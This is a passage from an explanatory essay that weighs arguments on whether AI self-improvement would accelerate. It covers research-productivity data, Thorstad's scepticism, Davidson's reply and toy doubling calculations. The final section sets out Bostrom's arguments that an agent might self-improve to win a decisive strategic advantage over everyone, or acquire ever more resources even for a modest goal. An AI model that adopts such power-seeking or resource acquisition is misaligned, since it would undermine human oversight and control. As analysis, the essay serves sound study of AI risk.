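- **Slightly above 1:** The world economy, which is full of intelligent agents reinvesting what they discover, has grown roughly exponentially for decades. A single AI would contribute only a tiny part of the total.
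- **Well above 1:** Evolution did not need exponentially more time for each gain in the intelligence of human ancestors. People have also never been able to use their discoveries to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons, while an AI could reinvest in its own hardware and algorithms.

Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, doubts that rapid growth could last long enough for AI to leave people far behind. He compares research to fishing in a pond, where people catch the easy fish first. The number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research fell from over 40 in the 1950s to less than one in the 2000s. Between 1971 and 2014, research on computer chips became eighteen times less productive. Thorstad also warns against extending a trend too far. A well-known 1960 model of population growth implied that the population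 would become infinite by 2026.

Chips kept improving through that eighteenfold drop in productivity because companies used far more money and researchers, so falling productivity doesn't settle the question. AI systems that do research could supply some of the extra effort themselves. Suppose AI systems do twice as much research each time their capability doubles, and the last doubling took 12 months. If each doubling takes 1.5 times as much research as the one before, the next will take 9 months and the one after that less than 7. If each takes three times as much, the next two will take 18 and 27 months.

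*Rebooting the Singularity*, which Tom Davidson co-wrote in reply to sceptics, argues that rapid growth is plausible. In an online discussion of the paper, a critic objected that copies of one AI researcher would share the same ideas and blind spots, so doubling their number would not double the research. If twice as many copies produced only 1.4 times as much useful research, the doubling that took 9 months in the example would take nearly 13, and progress would slow. Davidson's co-author replied that copies of a talented researcher could retrain and develop new ideas, while a lab that keeps hiring has to accept less talented people.

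The data don't show whether self-improvement would speed up on its own. One estimate covers software for linear programming, a standard type of optimisation problem. It puts the number of doublings in efficiency from each doubling of research effort between 0.82 and 2.42, with 90% confidence. In models that use this number, progress speeds up on its own only if the number is above 1.

Evidence from 2026 counts against part of the pessimistic case. In Yudkowsky's scenario for k below 1, human-level AI would not be worth the cost of building, but OpenAI's researchers already use large amounts of computing on coding agents. Computing use is an input to research and doesn't measure how much faster results arrive, so it can't show whether k is above 1. It also reflects decisions by people, not by the agents. A developer can count the gains from every copy and customer, so it may profit from improving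 a model whose own goals give it no reason to improve itself.

### Where the argument survives

Omohundro's curve flattens because each gain is usually worth less than the one before, but in a race, a small gain that puts an agent in front can be worth far more than all the earlier ones. Bostrom describes an extreme case, in which an agent with fairly unbounded goals is in a position to become the first superintelligence. It might then gain a decisive advantage over everyone else that lets it shape the future as it prefers. If that advantage is worth a million to the agent, and an upgrade raises its chance of getting it by one percentage point, the upgrade is worth 10,000, and using up resources worth 100 to make it would hardly matter.

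The case for self-improvement depends on the agent's goals and its lead over rivals. The advantage self-improvement offers is worth little to an agent whose goals are easy to satisfy in full, and an agent with equally strong rivals may never gain it. Bostrom accepts that competition complicates the argument in ways that nobody fully understands.

An agent with a modest goal may still seek more resources, though. Bostrom imagines one that only wants to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use its spare resources to check its count repeatedly. Suppose it values success at 1, is 99% sure of its count, and can remove nine-tenths of the remaining doubt with each check. The fourth check is worth 0.000009 and the fifth 0.0000009. If each check uses resources the agent values at 0.000001, it should stop after four. But if it has no other use for its resources and its goal doesn't count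 the effort as a loss, every further check is worth making, and the agent has a reason to acquire more resources and better ways of checking.
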